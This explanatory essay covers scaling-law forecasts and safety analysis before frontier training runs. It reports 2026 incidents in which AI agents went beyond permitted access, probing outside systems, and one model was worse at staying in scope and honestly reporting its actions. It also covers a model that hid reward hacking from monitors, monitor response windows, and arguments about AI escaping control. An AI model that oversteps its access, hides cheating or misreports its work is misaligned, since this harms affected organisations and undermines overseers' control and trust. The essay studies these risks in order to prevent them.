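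*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) reports better results from training a separate neural network to make the forecasts from a model's earlier test scores and its losses on individual pieces of text. Across 66 tasks, the network's average error was 1.99 percent, compared with 3.56 percent for a conventional S-shaped formula. The predicted 2.3-point gap between K2-Horizon's data mixtures was fairly small compared with these errors, though errors on individual tests partly cancel out when the scores from 13 tests are averaged.

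Some surprises come from the tests themselves. The OPT researchers found that performance on three tasks changed erratically with model size, and they suspected that the tests were too small. One had only 56 questions. If a model answers half of those correctly, chance alone gives its score a standard error of nearly 7 percentage points.

A model's abilities can also drop without any sign of it in the loss. During later training of a K2-Horizon model with 3.7 billion parameters, scores on two tests fell by about 28 and 15 points with no matching spike in the loss. Both scores had recovered by the next checkpoint the team tested, but an engineer watching only the loss would have had no reason to avoid the bad checkpoint.

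Choosing which small runs to do also takes skill. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026), AI agents chose and paid for their own small training runs. The scaling laws they found this way extrapolated less accurately than those they fitted when given all the results at the start.

These studies probably understate how often forecasts fail. The GPT-4, OPT and K2-Horizon runs all produced models good enough to publish, and a company has little reason to describe an expensive run that disappointed it.

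### How closely this resembles captive testing

Engineers did captive tests on the missile they were about to fly, with its engines at full thrust. A small training run tests a different, much smaller model, so it is more like the Redstone flights that gathered data for Jupiter. AI developers can do many more of these trials than the Army could, at a far smaller fraction of the full-scale cost. They also have a formula that relates the results to a larger model.

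The closest equivalent to a captive missile test is the beginning of the large run, because it uses the real model, data and chips. If engineers see a problem at any point in the run, they can stop, change a setting and resume from an earlier checkpoint. The Army could stop and adjust a Jupiter on a test stand, but not one that lost thrust 101 seconds into its flight.

Small runs give little warning of faults that depend on size. They use too few chips to show how often a cluster of thousands will stop, and they may not show how stable the large model will be. The largest K2-Horizon model had 13.8 rollbacks per 100,000 steps in the first phase of pretraining and 4.6 in the second, while four of the five smaller models had no more than 1.2. Size may not be the only reason for the difference, because the largest model lacked a stabilising feature that the team had built into most of the others.

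Other faults don't depend on size, and researchers miss them because they don't think to test for them. The K2-Horizon team trained its models on millions of programming sessions that always kept the code in a folder called "workspace". When the code was somewhere else, a model kept looking for that folder, and its success rate fell by 40 percent on tasks that did not give the location. The team discovered the problem by testing a trained model, since a lower forecast loss would not have revealed it. The team then varied the folders in the last stage of training before post-training.

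## Do expensive training runs lead developers to analyse safety before they train?

OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models twice between July and September 2026, and then held back a finished model. Before each pause, its models had gone beyond the access the company permitted them. Developers use small runs and scaling laws to protect a large training run, but they could not have foreseen this behaviour with those methods, which predict how capable a model will be, not how it will use its abilities.

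### Two pauses and a withheld model

The July pause followed an incident affecting Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), dated 18 August, describes a two-week halt in reinforcement learning for models the company meant to release. Engineers used the time to isolate research systems more strictly, test them for weaknesses and monitor more of the work. OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer, while researchers trained at smaller scale and gathered evidence that the models behaved as intended. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reports that the company had never paused development over safety before.

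The large run restarted on 28 August (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*, 2026). OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra six days later (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026).

Another incident followed on 20 September. The Beijing newspaper 北京商报 reports in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) that the monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes and staff intervened three minutes later. OpenAI halted training again and decided never to restart that run, although it had already penalised the model for this kind of behaviour. The company planned a new run with more alignment measures, meaning training to keep the model to its assigned task. The suspension lasted 11 days, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026).

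OpenAI said it expected to "hit pause" again as other problems emerged (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*).

OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour. Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, reports that the model did worse than its predecessor at staying within its authorised scope and reporting what it had done. Beaumont calls the decision a delay, but Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that OpenAI confirmed it would not release the model.

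Anthropic also paused some training. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that in mid-August Anthropic was still arguing that its safeguards made a pause on its most capable models unnecessary. About two weeks later, it disclosed that it had stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents of its own, according to Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026).

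### How much of this was prior analysis?

OpenAI's steps fall at different points in development.

| Step | What prompted it | Kind of work |
|---|---|---|
| Two-week halt in July | An incident during testing | Repair after a failure |
| Holding the largest run until 28 August | The same incident, and early tests of Astra | Prior analysis for that run |
| Abandoning a run in September | An incident in a test environment | Repair after a failure |
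| Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra | Tests of the trained model | Analysis before release |

OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction" to the July incident. It had another reason for them, because on 7 August it determined that it could not rule out Astra having reached the highest cybersecurity danger level in its safety rules. But that finding also came from testing a model it was already developing.

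OpenAI's decision to delay its largest run came closest to the Air Force's 1955 policy of captive tests before flight. OpenAI did cheaper work first and started the expensive run when it had more evidence. But it began the cheaper work after a failure, as the Army did when it stopped Jupiter flights in 1958 so that it could test the missiles' turbopumps.

OpenAI could probably have prevented the July incident with safeguards it already had. From later tests, the company concluded that those on its public products at the time would have stopped it. OpenAI also monitored its own research, but it concentrated on the work it considered riskiest and left some training and testing uncovered. It had misjudged where the danger lay. Correcting that mistake required a hazard analysis, in which engineers list every place where a model could use tools and ask what harm the model could do from there.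 This needed no new science.

After the September incident, OpenAI began looking for weaknesses in its research systems before a model found them. METR and Redwood Research, two outside AI safety research groups, reported several new vulnerabilities in those systems on 22 October, three weeks after training had resumed, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*.

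### What a pause costs

OpenAI wrote that its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays" to its research, but gave no figure. TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026) reports that the company spent $19.18 billion on research and development in 2025, including $10.59 billion paid to Microsoft. If the Microsoft payments were mostly for computing, OpenAI's research computing cost about $29 million a day.

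By mid-2026 it probably cost much more. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing spending triples each year, and The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) describes a sharp rise in total spending in the second half of 2026, so the table also shows the cost at three times the 2025 rate.

| Research computing left idle | July pause (14 days) | September pause (11 days) |
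|---|---|---|
| All of it, 2025 rate | $406 million | $319 million |
| A quarter of it, 2025 rate | $102 million | $80 million |
| All of it, three times that rate | $1.2 billion | $960 million |
| A quarter of it, three times that rate | $305 million | $239 million |

The rows for all research computing are upper bounds, because smaller training runs and other research continued through the July pause. OpenAI could also have given some of the idle chips other work. If a quarter of the computing was wasted, the two pauses together cost between $180 million and $540 million. The upper figure is slightly more than the $490 million that Epoch AI estimates it cost to train Grok 4. These sums leave out the abandoned run, the withheld model and the engineers' time. Investigating the July incident probably took another $4 million to $15 million of computing, according to experts Forlini consulted.

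The new monitoring may cost more than the pauses did. OpenAI estimates that it adds roughly 20 percent to the computing cost of the model activity it covers. If a quarter of research computing is monitored, the extra cost is 5 percent of the total, or about $530 million a year even at the 2025 rate. The two pauses cost $180 million at that rate.

If chip time were the only cost, OpenAI might therefore have saved money by monitoring less and accepting two such pauses a year. It chose the monitoring anyway because, it said, more capable models are riskier to develop and test. Like the danger of an accidental missile launch, that reason is unrelated to the cost of a trial.

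### What developers analyse before a run

Large AI developers have written safety frameworks that set out what they will do when a model becomes dangerous. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI will not release a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. If a model reaches Critical while still in development, OpenAI must also protect against harm during that stage, whether or not it plans a release. Anthropic's original *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) called for tests during training after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that counts better methods as well as more computing.

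Developers write these rules before a run, but they learn whether a model has crossed a threshold by testing it, so the analysis comes during training at the earliest. They could try to forecast dangerous abilities from smaller models, but those forecasts would be no more reliable than forecasts of other abilities.

The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) helps developers comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter covers models that could cause harm on a very large scale. The Act presumes that a model could do so if it is trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a fiftieth of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. Developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass that threshold, which those that plan their computing in advance may know before training starts. Under the code, they must confirm a written safety framework within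 four weeks of notifying the Commission. They run lighter tests at chosen points in development and complete a full risk assessment before release. They must also report serious incidents within days. The code therefore applies from the start of a training run, but at that stage it mainly requires a plan.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes several arguments a developer could make, for example that a model is incapable of causing a catastrophe or that outside controls would stop it from causing one. Developers can't show that a model is incapable until they have trained it, so they can make that argument only shortly before release.

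Developers can start an argument about controls earlier, because it concerns the systems around the model. *A Sketch of an AI Control Safety Case* (Korbak, Clymer and colleagues, 2025) outlines one for an AI agent that works inside an AI company and might try to leak sensitive information. A test team would build models that attempt the leak, and the developer would measure how often the controls caught them. The paper was published 18 months before OpenAI's July incident, so researchers had already analysed the general danger of a model misusing its access inside the company that made it.

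In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) applied systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) to the same imagined agent. Leveson developed this hazard analysis method for engineered systems such as aircraft and spacecraft. Analysts first decide which losses they want to prevent. They then map which people and machines control which others, and what information each controller receives. For every control action, they ask how it could lead to harm, such as by coming too late or not at all, and look for the causes.

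For example, OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its new monitoring detecting a concern. Staff then have another 30 minutes to show that the alert is false before they must pause the work. An analyst would treat "pause the run" as a control action that could come too late, and ask what a model could do in that hour. If that were unacceptable, engineers could restrict the model's tools or have software pause the run automatically. Analysts and engineers could do all this before training, because the analysis depends on the people, software and networks around the model.

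Mylius found that the method identified causes of harm that less structured analysis could miss. He also noted that the leading companies did not describe any structured hazard analysis in their published frameworks. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) adapted another engineering method to help analysts estimate how likely and how severe different harms are. Neither paper tests whether its method prevents accidents in a real training run.

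Developers have to make some safety decisions before pretraining. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text related to biological threats from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models lost little other ability, and teaching them the missing material later took far more training than it did with models that had only received safety post-training. The filtering used less than 1 percent of the training compute. A developer that considers this danger only after pretraining would have to repeat the run to get the same protection.

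| Practice | When the main analysis happens |
|---|---|
| Developers' safety frameworks | Rules before the run, tests during development and before release |
| EU code of practice | Plan near the start of the run, full assessment before release, reports after incidents |
| Safety cases | Mostly before release, though arguments about controls can come before the run |
| Structured hazard analysis | Possible before the run, but so far mostly researchers' trials |
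| Filtering training data | Before the run |

### When an unsafe model counts as a lost one

A capable model that behaves unsafely may look like a success, because it scores well and customers want it. If more post-training can correct the behaviour, a safety fault costs the developer much less than a failed run, so the developer has little financial reason to try to predict such faults before training.

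Suppose a developer plans one training run that costs as much as Grok 4's, and could do an analysis that lowers the chance of a serious safety fault by ten percentage points. Under the break-even rule, the value of the analysis depends on what the fault would cost. The table uses invented repair costs.

| What the developer has to do about the fault | Loss | Value of the analysis |
|---|---|---|
| More post-training | $10 million | $1 million |
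| Discard and repeat a reinforcement learning run | $100 million | $10 million |
| Discard the whole model | $490 million | $49 million |
| Discard the model and lose as much again through delay | $980 million | $98 million |

Post-training works fairly well, and if it always worked, the price of pretraining would hardly matter to safety analysis. In tests using disguised requests for prohibited help with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5 percent, compared with 59 percent for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also used the July incident to build a test in which models had a chance to exceed their assigned task. Without the safeguards on public products, GPT-5.6 Sol exceeded its task 56 percent of the time, and Astra never did.

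But the same company discarded a run in September and found that GPT-6.1 Astra behaved worse than its predecessor in some ways. Fixing one model evidently did not guarantee that the next would behave well. Those setbacks probably cost less than a full pretraining run, because the abandoned run seems to have been reinforcement learning and the version number suggests that GPT-6.1 Astra was built on the same pretrained model as GPT-6 Astra.

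Repairs can also conceal a fault. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025), mostly at OpenAI, penalised a model for reasoning openly about cheating on programming tasks. With enough of this training, the model kept cheating but stopped mentioning it in its reasoning. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters in August 2026 that the company knew of this risk and had designed its training to reduce it.

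The 2026 incidents gave developers a financial reason to analyse hazards that arise during training. Earlier models mostly answered questions during training, but newer ones also use tools and run programs, so they can do harm before release, and the developer may then have to stop the run. A developer trying to protect its investment still has no such reason to analyse harm that would occur only after release, such as criminals using the finished model.

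### Money already spent

A developer may be reluctant to abandon a model after spending hundreds of millions of dollars to train it. Pride or fear of admitting a loss can lead managers to keep a model they should abandon, but even a rational company would judge the model differently after training than before it.

Suppose a model costs $500 million to train and would bring in $800 million. A safety analysis would lead the developer to expect safety problems to cost it $400 million in lost customers, fines and lawsuits. If it does the analysis before training, it expects to lose $100 million overall and cancels the run. If it does the analysis afterwards, the $500 million is already spent, and it expects to be $400 million better off releasing the model than withholding it. It therefore releases a model that it would not have trained if it had done the analysis first.

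In this example, the timing of the analysis changes the decision whenever the expected safety cost is between $300 million and $800 million. If the model had cost $40 million to train, the range would be only $760 million to $800 million. The range is always as wide as the training cost, so expensive runs make early safety analysis more valuable, even for a company that cares only about profit.

OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra shows that developers don't always release what they have paid for. But OpenAI was already selling GPT-6 Astra, so it gave up only an improvement to an existing product. A developer with nothing else to sell would find it harder to withhold a model. Both OpenAI and Anthropic were also preparing to go public at the time. Andrew Freedman, who co-founded the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that how long the companies' efforts lasted and how strong they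 were would depend partly on market pressure.

### Who bears the harm

The developer in that example counted only its own losses. By October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its AI agents. Those organisations had to check their systems, and the cost of those checks may not appear in OpenAI's accounts. Douglas had a similar reason to spend less on test stands for Thor, because the Air Force owned the missiles that the stands might save.

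Regulation can shift some of the cost of an incident back to the developer. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. OpenAI's revenue in 2025 was $13.07 billion, so its maximum fine would be $392 million, or 80 percent of the estimated cost of training Grok 4. The threat is weaker than that comparison suggests, because an incident may lead to a smaller fine or none.

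Delay is a more certain consequence. OpenAI took 27 days to get from its first warning about Astra to a limited release, and says it delayed parts of Astra's development and release during that time to strengthen its protections. Preparing the protections before Astra needed them might have avoided some of that delay. OpenAI has since begun introducing alignment and security measures earlier in development, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

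Employees can also put pressure on developers. More than 1,100 people at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed a letter asking the US government to help build a way to slow AI development if necessary. OpenAI had recently lost several senior safety staff, and Freedman thought that more researchers would have left without the pause. A company that depends on a few hundred specialists has reason to worry about losing them, even when the people its models harm are neither customers nor investors.

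Together these pressures can be strong, but most act on a developer after something has gone wrong in public. They encourage it to prevent similar incidents much more than to search for dangers that nobody has seen yet.

### Learning from release or analysing first

OpenAI has long defended learning about safety from how people use its models. *Our Approach to AI Safety* (2023) argues that developers should release systems gradually and improve protections as they learn, because laboratory research cannot predict every way people will use or abuse a model. *How We Think about Safety and Alignment* (2025) adds that highly capable AI will probably arrive as a series of increasingly useful systems, and that developers can make each one safer by learning from the one before.

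This argument for fly-fix-fly is reasonable when failures are small, visible and easy to correct. Early aviators learned this way, and it is how the K2-Horizon team discovered its model's fault with folders. But gradual release does not protect against harm a model does during training, and OpenAI itself now requires stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training.

Safety engineers would prefer developers to look for hazards first. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, welcomed the 2026 pauses but told Nolan that companies should use the time to add "serious preventative controls, which still seem to be missing". Anthropic had begun some of this work before its incidents. In April it started moving product engineers to security, and the number moved eventually reached about 150.

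Hazard analysis is difficult to apply to general-purpose models because it usually begins with a description of where and how a system will operate. Khlaaf (2023) points out in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* that these models aren't limited to particular settings or uses, and proposes that developers define such limits. Nobody can list everyone who will use a chatbot or what they will ask it, in the way an analyst in 1962 could list the people near a missile silo. This is much less of a problem during training, when the developer chooses the tasks, tools and network connections. Training is therefore the easiest place for developers to start using hazard analysis, and the 2026 incidents gave them a financial reason to do so.

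### Failures that allow no second try

John Wentworth, an independent AI safety researcher, argues in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022) that humanity will probably survive if developers can see the faults in their AI systems and keep fixing them, so the dangerous cases are mostly ones where this process fails. It could fail because a model's abilities jumped suddenly or because a model deliberately hid its aims, but Wentworth thinks it could also fail without either. People may not know what to look for, or may train a model on human approval and so reward it for making problems look solved.

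Some evidence from 2026 supports the concern about unseen faults. Forlini reports that conduct leading up to the July incident had continued for months without OpenAI's employees knowing. The September incident triggered an alarm in 15 minutes, presumably in part because OpenAI had expanded its monitoring. In that case trial and error worked as its defenders hope, at least for a fault that the developer had already learned to watch for.

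Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, make a stronger argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They compare the first AI system powerful enough to overcome human control to a space probe, which engineers cannot bring back for repairs after launch. Developers can test weaker systems as often as they like, but people can still switch those systems off. If the methods fail on the first system that people cannot switch off, they argue, nobody will be left to correct them.

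People who expect gradual progress reply that each system will be only slightly more capable than the one before, so the lessons should mostly carry over. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a small increase in ability can still be enough for people to lose control of a system. The 2026 incidents cannot settle this disagreement, because staff were able to halt every model involved.

If a failed trial could kill everyone, almost any analysis that made failure less likely would be worth doing, even before a very cheap training run. A developer's financial incentives cannot match a danger of that size, because a company can lose no more than everything it owns. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that anyone yet has a good enough analysis, so they call for an international halt to the development of more powerful systems.
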